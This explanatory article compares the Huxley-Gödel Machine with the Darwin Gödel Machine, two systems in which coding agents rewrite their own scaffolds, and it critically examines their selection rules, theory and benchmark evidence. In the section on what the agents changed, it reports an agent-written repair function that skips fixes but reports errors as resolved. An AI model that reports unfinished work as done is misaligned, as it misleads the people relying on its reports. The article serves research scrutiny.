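# The Huxley-Gödel Machine as a response to the Darwin Gödel Machine

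## What did the Darwin Gödel Machine do, and what did Schmidhuber's group object to?

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) is a method for producing programs that write software and improve by rewriting their own code. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia released it in October 2025, and it appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. It was a response to the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a system with the same aim that researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI had released in May 2025.

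The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) both start from one program, make modified copies of it, test the copies, and pick one to modify next. DGM favours copies that score well on a programming benchmark, while HGM favours copies whose descendants score well. Both are named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help.

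### Coding agents and their benchmarks

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model, called the backbone model, to read, write and run code until it has finished a software task. The scaffold is the ordinary code around that model. It consists of the prompts, the tools that the model can call to open a file or run a command, and the logic that decides what happens next. DGM and HGM change only the scaffold. Since a scaffold is a folder of source files, an agent that can repair other software can in principle edit its own scaffold. Self-modification here means that the agent receives its own code as the repository and an improvement to that code as the task.

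The scores come from two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. Each SWE-bench task gives the agent a Python project and a real GitHub issue describing a problem, and the agent must change the code so that it passes tests the agent cannot see. DGM used SWE-bench Verified, a subset from which human reviewers had removed unsolvable tasks. Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages, including C++, Rust, Java and Go. Its tasks mostly require a new solution in one file, while a SWE-bench task may require edits to several files of a large project. Polyglot is also less well known, so its exercises are less likely to have been in the backbone model's training data.

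### The original Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that runs a problem solver, which may be mediocre at first, alongside a proof searcher. The proof searcher starts from axioms describing the hardware, the environment, the program's own code and the utility it should maximise. It looks for rewriting code together with a proof that running that code now yields higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is. Once it finds both, the rewrite runs and may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Leaving the program as it is would include continuing to search for better rewrites, so the proof also shows that rewriting now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber therefore called every accepted rewrite globally optimal. However, the machine must ignore any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove.

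Schmidhuber dealt with uncertainty in the Gödel Machine by adding the axioms of probability, so that it could prove statements about expected reward. Agents that run on language models pose a harder problem, because nobody has axioms from which to deduce how a particular model will behave when its scaffold changes. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that even a seemingly obvious improvement, such as adding code search or a test runner, has effects that depend on the model's training and the task. A testing tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) attributes the same difficulty to noisy evaluation and replaces the proof with a statistical certificate that bounds the probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement.

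### How DGM works

DGM replaces proof with testing. It keeps an archive of agents that starts with a single, deliberately simple one. That agent has a tool for running shell commands and a tool for viewing and editing files, but it can only view or overwrite whole files.

Each iteration begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. An agent's chance is proportional to a weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n}$$

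where α is the share of benchmark tasks it solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor rewards a high score, and steeply: an agent at 50% gets 0.5, an agent at 20% about 0.047. The second factor steers the search towards agents that have had few children. After nine working children the agent at 50% has a weight of 0.05, about level with a childless agent at 20%. No weight ever reaches zero, so every agent short of a perfect score keeps some chance.

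Next, a separate reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, its log from a failed task, and the results of the hidden tests. It then proposes one improvement, written as a GitHub issue, under instructions to make it useful for any repository. (On SWE-bench, a standing goal from the designers, such as avoiding empty answers, sometimes replaces the failed task.) The parent modifies its own code to implement the proposal, producing a child.

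The child is then tested in stages, because full evaluation takes a lot of computation. It attempts 10 tasks, mainly to show that it can still edit code, and if it passes, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the archive's top two goes on to a set of 200. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, however poorly it scores, and the rest are discarded. The 60 SWE-bench tasks come from only two Python projects, Django and Sphinx, and the scores are coarse because each task is worth 1.7 percentage points.

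The agents cannot alter the rules of the search itself, meaning the upkeep of the archive and the choice of parents.

### Results

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the 200 SWE-bench tasks used, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. OpenHands, the best human-designed open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had checked, solved 51.0% of the same tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the starting agent solved 14.2% and the best agent 30.7%. The SWE-bench run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, as its backbone, took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

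Many of the changes were ones a human engineer might have added. The agents became able to view a range of lines and replace a single string, and later to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. Some of the improvement carried over to other backbone models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scaffold evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot transferred less well, scoring 36.8% with the same model, compared with 35.6% for the original.

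Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the system with one component removed or changed (ablations). The Polyglot figures here come from the smaller test set used to guide the search, which is why DGM's score is 38.0%.

| Version | What differs | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | – | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No self-improvement | The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
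| No archive | Only the latest working agent can be a parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy | The best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The greedy version imitates the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) from *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025). SICA always builds on the best agent so far, judged by benchmark score, cost and speed. Its score rose from 17% to 53% on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

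There is strong evidence that the archive helps, since without it the system barely improved on either benchmark. The evidence that self-improvement helps is weaker on SWE-bench, where the public logs hold one run of each version. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, simulated those runs many times. The best score mostly fell between 37% and 65% for DGM and between 31% and 59% for the version in which the starting agent makes every edit. These ranges overlap so much that an 11-point gap could be luck. The evidence is stronger on Polyglot, where Zhang and colleagues ran DGM three times and got a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, well above the 28.0% of the version without self-improvement.

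### The key assumption

Zhang and colleagues treat a high score on GitHub issues as a sign that an agent will make a good parent, because self-modification is itself a coding task. An agent that has become better at editing repositories should also be better at editing its own code. They call this a "key assumption" of the work, and it lets them use one score both to measure how good an agent is now and to estimate how well it will improve itself.

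Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, who co-wrote the DGM paper, have since described its limits with a new group of co-authors in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They call the assumption "limiting" and think it unlikely to hold outside coding, since an agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, need not get better at modifying its code. They also point out that DGM's instruction step is fixed. o1 decides what to improve, using a prompt that no agent can edit, and a parent's own skill matters only when it implements the proposal. This is a limitation even within coding, because deciding what to improve is arguably the harder half of self-improvement.

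Rong He's analysis of the logs is a more direct test of the assumption that higher-scoring agents make better edits. In the SWE-bench run, the change in score from parent to child did not tend to grow with the parent's quality, and the estimated relationship was slightly negative. Self-editing did produce working children more often. When agents edited themselves, 49% of attempts on SWE-bench produced a working child, compared with 33% when the starting agent did all the editing. On Polyglot, the figures were 75% and 23%.

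The benchmark score can still help in choosing parents. Children inherited most of their parent's advantage in the same run, so a strong agent's child starts from a higher base even if the edit that produced it is only average. In the simulations mentioned above, He gave the edits an average effect of zero, and the median run still reached 51% through selection alone, compared with DGM's 50%. Because the simulation took its settings from the same runs, He treats this only as a check that selection could suffice. Still, DGM's rising curve is weak evidence that its agents were getting better at improving themselves.

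### The objection from KAUST

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption that agents with higher benchmark scores produce better descendants. They argue that a high-scoring agent's descendants may improve little, while a lower-scoring agent's descendants may end up far better. They call an agent's capacity to lead to better agents its metaproductivity, and the gap between this capacity and the benchmark score the Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch. They support the claim with correlations from finished runs.

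Such a gap could arise if one agent learns to try every task five times and submit the best attempt, while another reorganises its file-editing tool. The first agent's score jumps, but its code becomes more tangled and the gain can't be repeated. The second agent's score doesn't change at first, but every later change becomes easier to make. A search guided by scores will use most of its computation on the first agent. Wang and colleagues call this "overly greedy" because it counts a modification's immediate gain and ignores the later improvements it makes possible. They instead rate an agent by the test results of its whole clade, the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

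"Greedy" fits SICA, which always builds on its top-scoring agent, but it fits DGM much less well. Zhang and colleagues built DGM's archive around "stepping stones", interesting but suboptimal solutions that may enable a later breakthrough, and they ran a greedy version to show what a search loses without them. A search that built only on the current best agent would have abandoned the line that led to DGM's best SWE-bench agent. In that line, a child scored below its parent at iterations 4 and 56, but later descendants outscored every earlier agent.

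Both groups therefore accept that weak ancestors can matter, but they disagree about which evidence the search should use to find promising ones. DGM's formula uses an agent's own score and its number of working children, but not how well those children did. An agent with nine excellent children loses as much weight as one with nine poor ones. Successful descendants enter the archive with their own scores and can attract the search themselves, but they don't raise the ancestor's weight. If its value lay in being easy to improve, DGM would return to it only by chance.

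Judging a self-modification by what follows it is an old idea in Schmidhuber's work. In *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) described a learning program that saved the old version of whatever it changed in itself. At intervals, the Success-Story Algorithm checked whether the program had earned more reward per unit of time since a change than over a longer period that began before it. If not, the algorithm undid the change. The reward counted since a change included reward from later changes it had helped make possible, so an early modification could be kept because of what it led to. Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, described the method as simple, general and "waiting to be re-discovered". Wang and colleagues list the algorithm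 among their forerunners, though it worked on a single program over a single lifetime and had no tree of agents to choose from.

The dispute has been cooperative. The KAUST group built HGM on DGM's released code and also took the starting agent for its comparisons from that code. In its paper, the group thanks Jenny Zhang and Shengran Hu, DGM's two lead authors, for sharing their insights and their experience implementing the system.

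## How does the Huxley-Gödel Machine work, and in what sense does it approximate the Gödel machine?

HGM keeps DGM's growing tree of self-modifying agents but changes how the search uses its budget. At each step, HGM either creates one new agent or tests one existing agent on a single benchmark task. It decides which agent to modify by using the test results of each agent's whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Wang and colleagues justify the use of clades with a theorem about Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

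### Clade-metaproductivity

Suppose a search has grown a tree of agents and has some budget left. It modifies agent *a* next, carries on by its usual rules until the budget runs out, and then picks one agent from *a*'s clade. The clade-metaproductivity (CMP) of *a* is the expected utility of the agent picked, where utility means the share of benchmark tasks it solves. Wang and colleagues write this as

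$$\mathrm{CMP}_\pi(\mathcal{T},a)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}_B\sim p_\pi(\cdot\mid\mathcal{T},a)}\left[U\left(\arg\max_{a'\in C(\mathcal{T}_B,a)}\mathrm{Score}_\pi(a')\right)\right]$$

Here π is the search policy (the rules for choosing what to modify and test), 𝒯 is the current tree, and 𝒯_B is the tree when the budget runs out. C(𝒯_B, a) is *a*'s clade in that final tree, Score ranks the candidates for the final choice, and U is utility. The expectation averages over random outcomes, such as the edits the language model writes. If Score always ranks the best agent first, CMP is the expected utility of the best agent in the final clade.

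CMP depends on the agent, the remaining budget and the policy. A code reorganisation whose benefits emerge slowly raises CMP more with 50 modifications left than with two, and raises it little if the policy never returns to that branch.

Wang and colleagues also define global metaproductivity (GMP), which has the same formula as CMP except that the final agent can come from anywhere in the tree. GMP is the search's actual objective, since HGM may return an agent from any branch. They use CMP instead because they consider GMP too broad to estimate, and because the Gödel machine's decisions about modifications are based only on the current agent and its descendants.

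### Estimating CMP from test results

Nobody can calculate CMP during a search, because it depends on agents that do not exist yet. HGM uses the share of tests that the clade has passed so far:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tests passed by all agents in } a\text{'s clade}}{\text{tests taken by all agents in } a\text{'s clade}}$$

An agent's estimate therefore rises when its descendants do well and falls when they do badly, even if its own score stays the same. Pooling also provides more data, which matters because each test runs a coding agent on a software task and can take up to an hour. If an agent passes half of 20 tests, the standard error of its pass rate is about 11 percentage points. With 40 tests from the whole clade, it falls to about 8 points.

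### The search, step by step

HGM first decides whether to create an agent or test one. It creates one whenever

$$N^{0.6}\ge \text{number of agents in the tree}$$

where N is the number of tests so far. This gives about 55 agents after 800 tests and about 220 after 8,000. The rule comes from research on "infinite-armed bandits", in which a gambler with an unlimited supply of slot machines must decide when to stop learning about the old ones and try a new one. Early in the search, HGM adds an agent after every three or four tests. By the 800th test, the gap has grown to about 24.

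DGM and SICA test each new agent immediately after creating it, so they don't have this choice. Wang and colleagues object that a new agent can fail nine tasks in a row and still be given more tests, while an older agent with some successes gets none. HGM can stop testing a weak new agent after a few failures and return to it later.

HGM chooses a parent using Thompson sampling, a method William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between options whose success rates are uncertain. The method represents what is known about each option as a Beta distribution, a curve over success rates from 0 to 1. In *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011), an untried option starts at Beta(1, 1), which makes every rate equally likely. Each success adds one to the first number and each failure adds one to the second, so the curve narrows around the observed rate as results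 come in.

The method then draws one random value from each option's curve and picks the option with the highest value. This is usually an option with a good record, but an option with few results has a wide curve, so its value is sometimes the highest. HGM treats every agent in the tree as an option, bases each agent's curve on the passes and failures of its whole clade, and modifies the agent it picks.

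HGM chooses which agent to test in the same way, but it uses only each agent's own results, not those of its descendants. The chosen agent attempts one task, and HGM adds the result to that agent's record and to the clade records of all its ancestors.

Both choices become less random as the budget runs out. HGM multiplies the two numbers in each Beta distribution by the total budget divided by the remaining budget. This factor is 1 at the start, 2 at the halfway point and 10 when a tenth of the budget is left. Multiplying both numbers narrows the distribution without changing its mean, so HGM chooses the agent with the best record more often.

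At the end, HGM returns what Wang and colleagues call the "best-belief agent". It scores each agent by a low percentile of the Beta distribution based on the agent's own results, and returns the one with the highest score. This cautious estimate penalises agents with few tests. At the 1st percentile, an agent that passed 9 of 10 tests scores about 0.53, while one that passed 45 of 60 scores about 0.60, so HGM would choose the second despite its lower pass rate.

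(The formula in the HGM paper has the incomplete beta function where the percentile requires its inverse. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, a system built on HGM, give the inverse.)

All of the HGM experiments used an asynchronous version, in which many processes work on the same tree. When a process finishes creating or testing an agent, it adds the result to the shared record and immediately starts another step with the latest data, so no processor has to wait for a slow task elsewhere. When deciding whether to create or test, each process also counts the steps still running. The search begins by creating several modifications of the starting agent in parallel, because the first tests would otherwise all go to the few agents that were ready first.

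Running asynchronously makes agents look better at first than they are, because they tend to finish easy tasks sooner than hard ones. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass their first ten tests before their scores dropped quickly, and they report that this bias had almost disappeared after 50 tests. But in a search with 800 tests, at most 16 of the roughly 55 agents can have taken 50, so the bias affects most of the tree. The cautious final choice gives some protection against it.

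### A worked example

Agents A and B have each taken 20 tests, and each has two children that have taken 10 tests each. A scored higher than B, but B's children scored higher than A's.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Own tests passed | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Tests passed by each child | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Tests passed by the clade | 20 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| DGM's weight | 0.24 | 0.09 |
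| HGM's distribution | Beta(21, 21) | Beta(25, 17) |
| Mean of that distribution | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Middle 90% of that distribution | 0.37 to 0.63 | 0.47 to 0.72 |

Both agents have two working children, so DGM's choice between them depends on their own scores, and it would modify A 73% of the time. HGM would usually modify B. The two Beta distributions overlap a good deal, so at the start of a search B gets the higher draw about 81% of the time. With the same results, that would rise to about 90% halfway through the budget and over 99% with a tenth of the budget left.

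To choose which of the two to test, HGM would use their own results and pick A about nine times out of ten. A would also beat B in the final selection. HGM can therefore treat B as the better parent and A as the better agent, whereas DGM uses one score for both purposes.

In a real search, the four children would also be candidates, and under either rule one of B's children would be the most likely to be chosen as the next parent. DGM and HGM can therefore end up in the same branch. They differ on whether to go back to B itself and try a third modification.

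### Theorem 1

Wang and colleagues connect CMP to the Gödel machine through a simplified version of that machine, which repeatedly chooses between a parent and its newest child. If it accepts the child, the child becomes the new parent; otherwise, the old parent stays. The parent then produces another child, and this repeats until the budget runs out. The machine must return either the last parent or the last child.

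The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Only the utility of the final agent counts, and nothing earns a reward along the way.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's chance of passing a task does not depend on when it takes the test or on what happened before.
- Proofs use up none of the budget.
- Each self-modification costs exactly one unit of budget.

The full statement in the appendix adds the assumptions that the machine knows the utility function completely and that the budget is finite and known. Under these assumptions, Theorem 1 shows that access to a CMP oracle (a hypothetical source of exact CMP values) is sufficient to implement the Gödel machine.

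The proof uses the value function from reinforcement learning, written Q. For each choice, Q gives the expected final result of making that choice now and following the policy afterwards. A machine that has the Q values of both the parent and the child can pick the better one, which is the decision a Gödel machine would reach by proof. The proof must then show that CMP equals Q.

Suppose the machine picks agent *a*. Every later parent is then either *a* or one of its descendants, and every new child descends from *a*, so the last parent and the last child are both in *a*'s clade. Q is the expected utility of whichever of these two the machine returns. CMP is the expected utility of the agent selected from *a*'s clade. CMP equals Q because the machine can select only the last parent or the last child. If the parent and child have equal values, the machine keeps the parent, as the original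 Gödel machine would.

Wang and colleagues fairly call this "a simple observation", since anyone who knows the exact value of every option in a decision problem can choose the best one. The theorem also shows that the clade contains all the relevant agents, because this machine can never return to an agent outside it.

The assumptions also remove much of what made the original problem hard. Schmidhuber's machine had a single life, and it could have spent the time it used searching for a proof on earning reward instead. Its utility function accounted for that time. In Theorem 1, proofs use none of the budget, and the machine is given the quality of each agent. HGM has to find this out by testing, and its experiments measure the budget in tests.

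Repeatability is the easiest assumption to accept, since a benchmark can restore the same files before every attempt. But Iacob and colleagues, who also rely on it, warn that it can hold less well if a provider updates the language model during a search or a tool behaves unpredictably.

### From the theorem to the method

Wang and colleagues conclude that HGM "approximates the original Gödel Machine" because it estimates CMP. That conclusion requires CMP to be the right guide for HGM's own search and the clade's pass rate to be close to CMP, but the theorem doesn't establish either.

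CMP equals the value function only when the machine can never go back to an agent it has passed over. HGM can return to any agent in the tree, so the value function of its search is GMP, according to the paper. Ranking the whole tree by exact CMP would also favor the starting agent too much. Its clade is the entire tree, so its CMP takes in the best agent found anywhere, and it would rank at or near the top throughout the search even if modifying it again were useless. HGM avoids this problem because its estimate, unlike CMP, is an average. The starting agent gets the pass rate of the whole tree, and any branch that is better than average can beat it.

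The estimate can also mislead because it is an average over a clade, while CMP depends only on the one agent that the search finally selects. Failed siblings therefore lower the estimate without lowering CMP. Suppose one clade has an agent that solves 80% of tasks and four that solve 30%, while another has five agents that all solve 50%. If every agent takes the same number of tests, the first clade averages 40% and the second 50%, so HGM favors the second, although the best agent is in the first.

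Wang and colleagues partly address this by having HGM give more tests to agents that do well. The best agents then count for more in the average, which the paper describes as a "soft maximum". If the 80% agent had taken 100 tests and its four relatives 10 each, the first clade would average 66% and rank higher. How well this works depends on how early the search identifies the strong agent.

The estimate is also based on past results, while CMP concerns agents that the search has yet to create. A clade that improved quickly and then stopped improving keeps its good record. An ancestor gets as much credit for a test passed by a distant descendant as for one passed by its own child, even if the distant descendant has replaced all the code it inherited. *Beyond the Node* (Lai, Lai and Liu, 2026) uses similar clade counts in a search where language models write heuristics for problems such as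 vehicle routing. It gives a descendant's results less weight the further the descendant is from the ancestor, so that credit goes to ancestors that plausibly contributed.

A new agent has no children, so its clade contains only itself and HGM can evaluate it only by its own score. This is the same evidence that Wang and colleagues criticise DGM for using. If an agent reorganises its code in a way that will help later but lowers its score now, HGM is unlikely to select it as a parent, and without children it produces no evidence of that later benefit. Much as in DGM, it has to be selected by chance.

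More testing would not close these gaps. With unlimited tests on a fixed set of agents, the estimate would converge to a weighted average of those agents' performance, not to the expected result of the best future agent. Wang and colleagues do not prove a limit on how far apart the two can be. HGM approximates the Gödel machine in the loose sense that it judges a self-modification by what it leads to. Experiments would have to show whether the clade's pass rate is a useful guide to that.

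HGM can also change less of itself than the Gödel machine can. People wrote its rules for creating, choosing and testing agents, including the exponent of 0.6 and the schedule for reducing randomness. As in DGM, the agents cannot change these rules, whereas Schmidhuber's machine could rewrite even its proof searcher.

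## Does the paper show that scores mislead and that its method finds better agents?

Wang and colleagues support HGM with three experiments. The first tests how well benchmark scores and clade results predict an agent's best descendant, the second runs HGM, DGM and SICA on equal budgets, and the third compares an HGM agent with agents designed by people. ICLR (2026) chose the paper for one of its 224 oral presentations, out of 19,525 submissions. The evidence is weaker than its selection might suggest, mainly because the paper reports no repeat runs and the differences are often only one or two tasks.

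### Predicting the best descendant

In the first experiment, Wang and colleagues examined the tree of agents after each method had finished its search. For every agent, they recorded the highest pass rate among its descendants, excluding the agent itself. They then calculated how closely this maximum correlated with the number each method uses to judge an agent, which is the agent's own benchmark score for DGM and SICA and the pass rate of the agent's clade for HGM.

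The clade's pass rate includes the best descendant's own tests, which also determine the target. To prevent this leakage, Wang and colleagues excluded the agent's own results and the whole branch containing the best descendant. Suppose an agent passed 10 of 20 tests and has two children. The first child's branch passed 12 of 20 and contains the best descendant, while the second child's branch passed 9 of 20. During a search, HGM would rate the agent at 31 out of 60, or 52%. In this experiment, only the second branch counts, so the rating is 9 out of 20, or 45%.

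| Correlation with the best descendant | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGM (clade results, adjusted) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |
| DGM (own score) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| SICA (own score) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |

The weighted figures, which the paper shows in its opening chart, give more influence to agents rated on more tests, while the unweighted figures count every agent equally. Without weighting, HGM's lead over DGM on SWE-bench shrinks from 0.49 to 0.11 and its lead over SICA shrinks from 0.33 to 0.07, but its lead on Polyglot grows.

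The low correlations for DGM and SICA are the paper's evidence for the Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch. But they are all positive, so agents with higher scores tended to have better descendants. Squaring the correlations shows that the score accounted for about 8% to 20% of the variation. The score was therefore a weak guide in these runs, which is a milder finding than that scores mislead.

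Even this may understate how informative a score can be. A score from 60 tasks is a rough measure of an agent, and DGM stops testing some agents after 10. The best descendant's pass rate is just as rough. Agents in one tree also tend to be similar, so luck on a few tasks can change their order. All of this pulls a correlation towards zero, even if an agent's true ability strongly affects its descendants.

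The paper does not report confidence intervals or the number of agents behind each correlation. SICA tests every agent on all 60 SWE-bench tasks, and its run broke down after 360 tests, enough for about six agents. With six agents, a correlation of 0.444 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.57 to 0.92. HGM's tree is larger, but its agents are not independent data points, because a parent, a grandparent and a great-grandparent can all have the same best descendant, and their clades share many test results.

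Wang and colleagues also scored each estimate on its own method's tree, which makes it hard to tell how much better HGM's estimate is. The trees differ in size, shape and number of tests per agent, so part of HGM's advantage could come from its tree being easier to predict. A fairer comparison would have used HGM's tree alone and checked whether an agent's own score or its clade's results better predicted its best descendant.

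The two kinds of estimate also use different information. An agent's own score is available once it has been tested, but the adjusted HGM estimate needs results from a second branch of descendants, so it doesn't exist for agents with fewer than two children. These are the agents for which a search has the least evidence. The adjusted estimate is also calculated after the search, so it can include tests run after the best descendant appeared. It shows that one branch of a family tends to resemble another, which is a weaker result than forecasting which family will improve.

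Such a resemblance would arise if children inherit most of their parent's ability, as He found in DGM's logs. Two branches that start from a good agent would both tend to be good. This inheritance would still be a reason to pool relatives' results, but it would not show that agents have a separate capacity for self-improvement that their scores don't measure.

### Equal budgets

The second experiment gave HGM, DGM and SICA the same starting agent and 800 benchmark tests each. On SWE-bench, all three used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write self-modifications and the cheaper GPT-5 mini to attempt the tasks. On Polyglot, they used Alibaba's open Qwen3-Coder models, the 480B version for self-modification and the 30B version for the tasks.

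| | SWE-bench tasks solved | Polyglot tasks solved | CPU-hours, SWE-bench | CPU-hours, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 24 of 60 (40.0%) | 12 of 59 (20.3%) | – | – |
| SICA | 30 (50.0%) | 15 (25.4%) | Did not finish | 572 |
| DGM | 32 (53.3%) | 16 (27.1%) | 1,231 | 2,385 |
| HGM | 34 (56.7%) | 18 (30.5%) | 517 | 347 |

(Wang and colleagues report percentages. The task counts follow from them, and the Polyglot percentages fit a set of 59 tasks.)

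HGM came first on both benchmarks, but its agent solved only two more tasks than DGM's on each. In the most favorable case for HGM, its agent solved everything that DGM's agent solved plus two other tasks. If the agents were equally good, either would have been equally likely to be the one that solved each of those two tasks, so the same agent would solve both half the time. By the same reasoning, even HGM's four-task lead over SICA on SWE-bench would arise by luck at least one time in eight.

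That calculation compares two finished agents. Comparing the methods is even harder, because another run of the same method could produce a better or worse agent. When Zhang and colleagues ran DGM three times on Polyglot, the standard deviation was 2.3 percentage points. HGM's lead over DGM on Polyglot is 3.4 points, based on one run of each. The three earlier runs used different models and a different test set, so their standard deviation is only a rough guide. *HarnessBank* (2026), a later study of self-improving agents, credits a method only if its gain exceeds two standard errors. On its 26 SWE-bench tasks, it could not distinguish the methods it compared.

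SICA's result on SWE-bench is also incomplete. Its requests repeatedly exceeded the language model's length limit, and the run stalled after 360 of the 800 tests. By then it had found an agent that solved only two fewer tasks than DGM's.

HGM and DGM had the same number of tests but not the same number of self-modifications. HGM's rule for creating agents gives it about 55 after 800 tests. DGM can fully test only about 13 agents with 800 tests, because each takes 60. Even if half of its children failed at the ten-task stage, it would create only about 23. So HGM probably had two to four times as many chances to produce a good agent. This is an advantage of testing agents one task at a time, but it could also help a search that didn't use clades. The budget also leaves out the cost of the extra self-modifications, each of which calls the more expensive model.

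The short budget also matters because a search that ends after one or two dozen agents gives an archive of stepping stones little time to lead to better ones. In DGM's original run, one of the dips in performance on the way to its best SWE-bench agent came at iteration 56 of 80. The result therefore concerns which method does better early on, and is little evidence of how the two would compare in a search as long as DGM's original one.

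HGM's advantage in computing time is much larger. DGM used 2.4 times as many CPU-hours as HGM on SWE-bench and 6.9 times as many on Polyglot. These are allocated hours, which include time when the reserved processors were idle. Wang and colleagues claimed "less wall-clock time" in their abstract of 28 October 2025, but changed this to "fewer allocated CPU hours" in the conference version. Much of the saving probably comes from running asynchronously, and DGM could do something similar while keeping its own rules.

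HGM differs from DGM in how it picks parents, when it creates agents, how it divides up tests, how it schedules the work and how it chooses the final agent. Wang and colleagues report no ablation that changes only one of these. The most informative ablation would keep the rest of HGM but pick parents by each agent's own results instead of its clade's. If that version did as well, the higher scores could not be attributed to CMP.

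The choice of models may also have put DGM and SICA at a disadvantage. Their benchmark scores measure how well a scaffold works with GPT-5 mini, while GPT-5 makes the edits. A tool that helps the smaller model avoid mistakes could raise the score without making GPT-5 any better at rewriting an agent. In DGM's original SWE-bench run, the same model did both jobs, so the score was closer to the skill it stood for. (On Polyglot, DGM had also used separate models.)

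For similar reasons, HGM's 56.7% cannot be compared with the 50.0% that Zhang and colleagues published for DGM. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) points out that the two results came from different models. DGM's figure also comes from 200 tasks and a starting agent that scored 20.0%, while HGM's comes from 60 tasks and a starting agent that scored 40.0%. The close match between the published Polyglot results, 30.5% for HGM and 30.7% for DGM, is a coincidence, since DGM's figure is for the full benchmark, with OpenAI's o3-mini attempting the tasks.

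### What the agents changed

Wang and colleagues do not say which modifications raised the scores, but they describe two that they found interesting. In one, an agent learned to make several rounds of changes within a single self-modification step. They describe the agent as "self-motivated" to modify itself, since nobody had told it to repeat the process.

The code in the paper that illustrates this is less impressive. It adds a function meant to diagnose and repair errors after a failed test. For a missing Python module, the function only records that it "would attempt to install" the module and, according to a comment, skips the installation. It handles syntax errors and failed tests in much the same way, and then reports the errors as resolved. The paper gives no score for this agent, so the change may have helped for other reasons or not at all.

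The other example is a side effect of how agents saved their work. Many wrote their changes to a patch file inside their own code. When a later agent changed that file, the new patch recorded edits to a record of edits, with several layers of plus and minus signs. Wang and colleagues think this format could encourage far-sighted changes because it shows how one modification affects the next. It could equally be clutter that successive agents failed to clean up, and the paper includes no test to distinguish the two.

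### What "human-level" means

In the third experiment, Wang and colleagues ran a larger search, with 8,000 tests, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They removed the starting agent's file-editing tool, leaving it only shell commands, and raised the time limit from one hour to five. With GPT-5 mini, the starting agent solved 53.2% of the tasks (266) and the final agent solved 61.4% (307). The final agent scored higher than every human-designed agent on the official leaderboard that used GPT-5 mini, and ranked among the top ten checked entries of any kind.

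A gain of 41 tasks is much less likely to be due to luck than a gain of two. But the search chose the agent using these same tasks, so part of the gain may not carry over to others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both human-designed and machine-designed agents can overfit to a benchmark. They didn't run DGM or SICA at this scale, so the result shows that HGM can improve an agent, but not that it does so better than those methods.

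The researchers tested for overfitting with SWE-bench Lite, another selection of 300 tasks, of which 93 are also in Verified. The other 207 were new to the agent. They compared the agent with SWE-agent, the human-designed agent that led the checked entries on the Lite leaderboard on 22 September 2025.

| Agent and backbone model | 207 unseen tasks | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, GPT-5 mini | 34.8% | 44.0% |
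| SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 39.6% | 47.6% |
| HGM's agent, GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 49.0% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.3% | 56.7% |
| HGM's agent, GPT-5 | 48.8% | 57.3% |

The improvement over the starting agent was 5.3 points on the unseen tasks, compared with 8.2 points on the tasks used in the search. The 5.3 points amount to 11 more tasks solved out of 207, which suggests a modest general improvement. The difference would be statistically significant only if the two agents' results differed on about 25 tasks or fewer, and the paper does not give that number.

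The "human-level" claim rests on the last two rows of the table. HGM's agent with GPT-5 solved 57.3% of the Lite tasks, while the leading human-designed entry solved 56.7%, a difference of two tasks. But the two entries used different language models, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the scaffold and how much to the model. Wang and colleagues did not report results for SWE-agent or their own starting agent with GPT-5. Either result would have helped to show what the evolved scaffold added.

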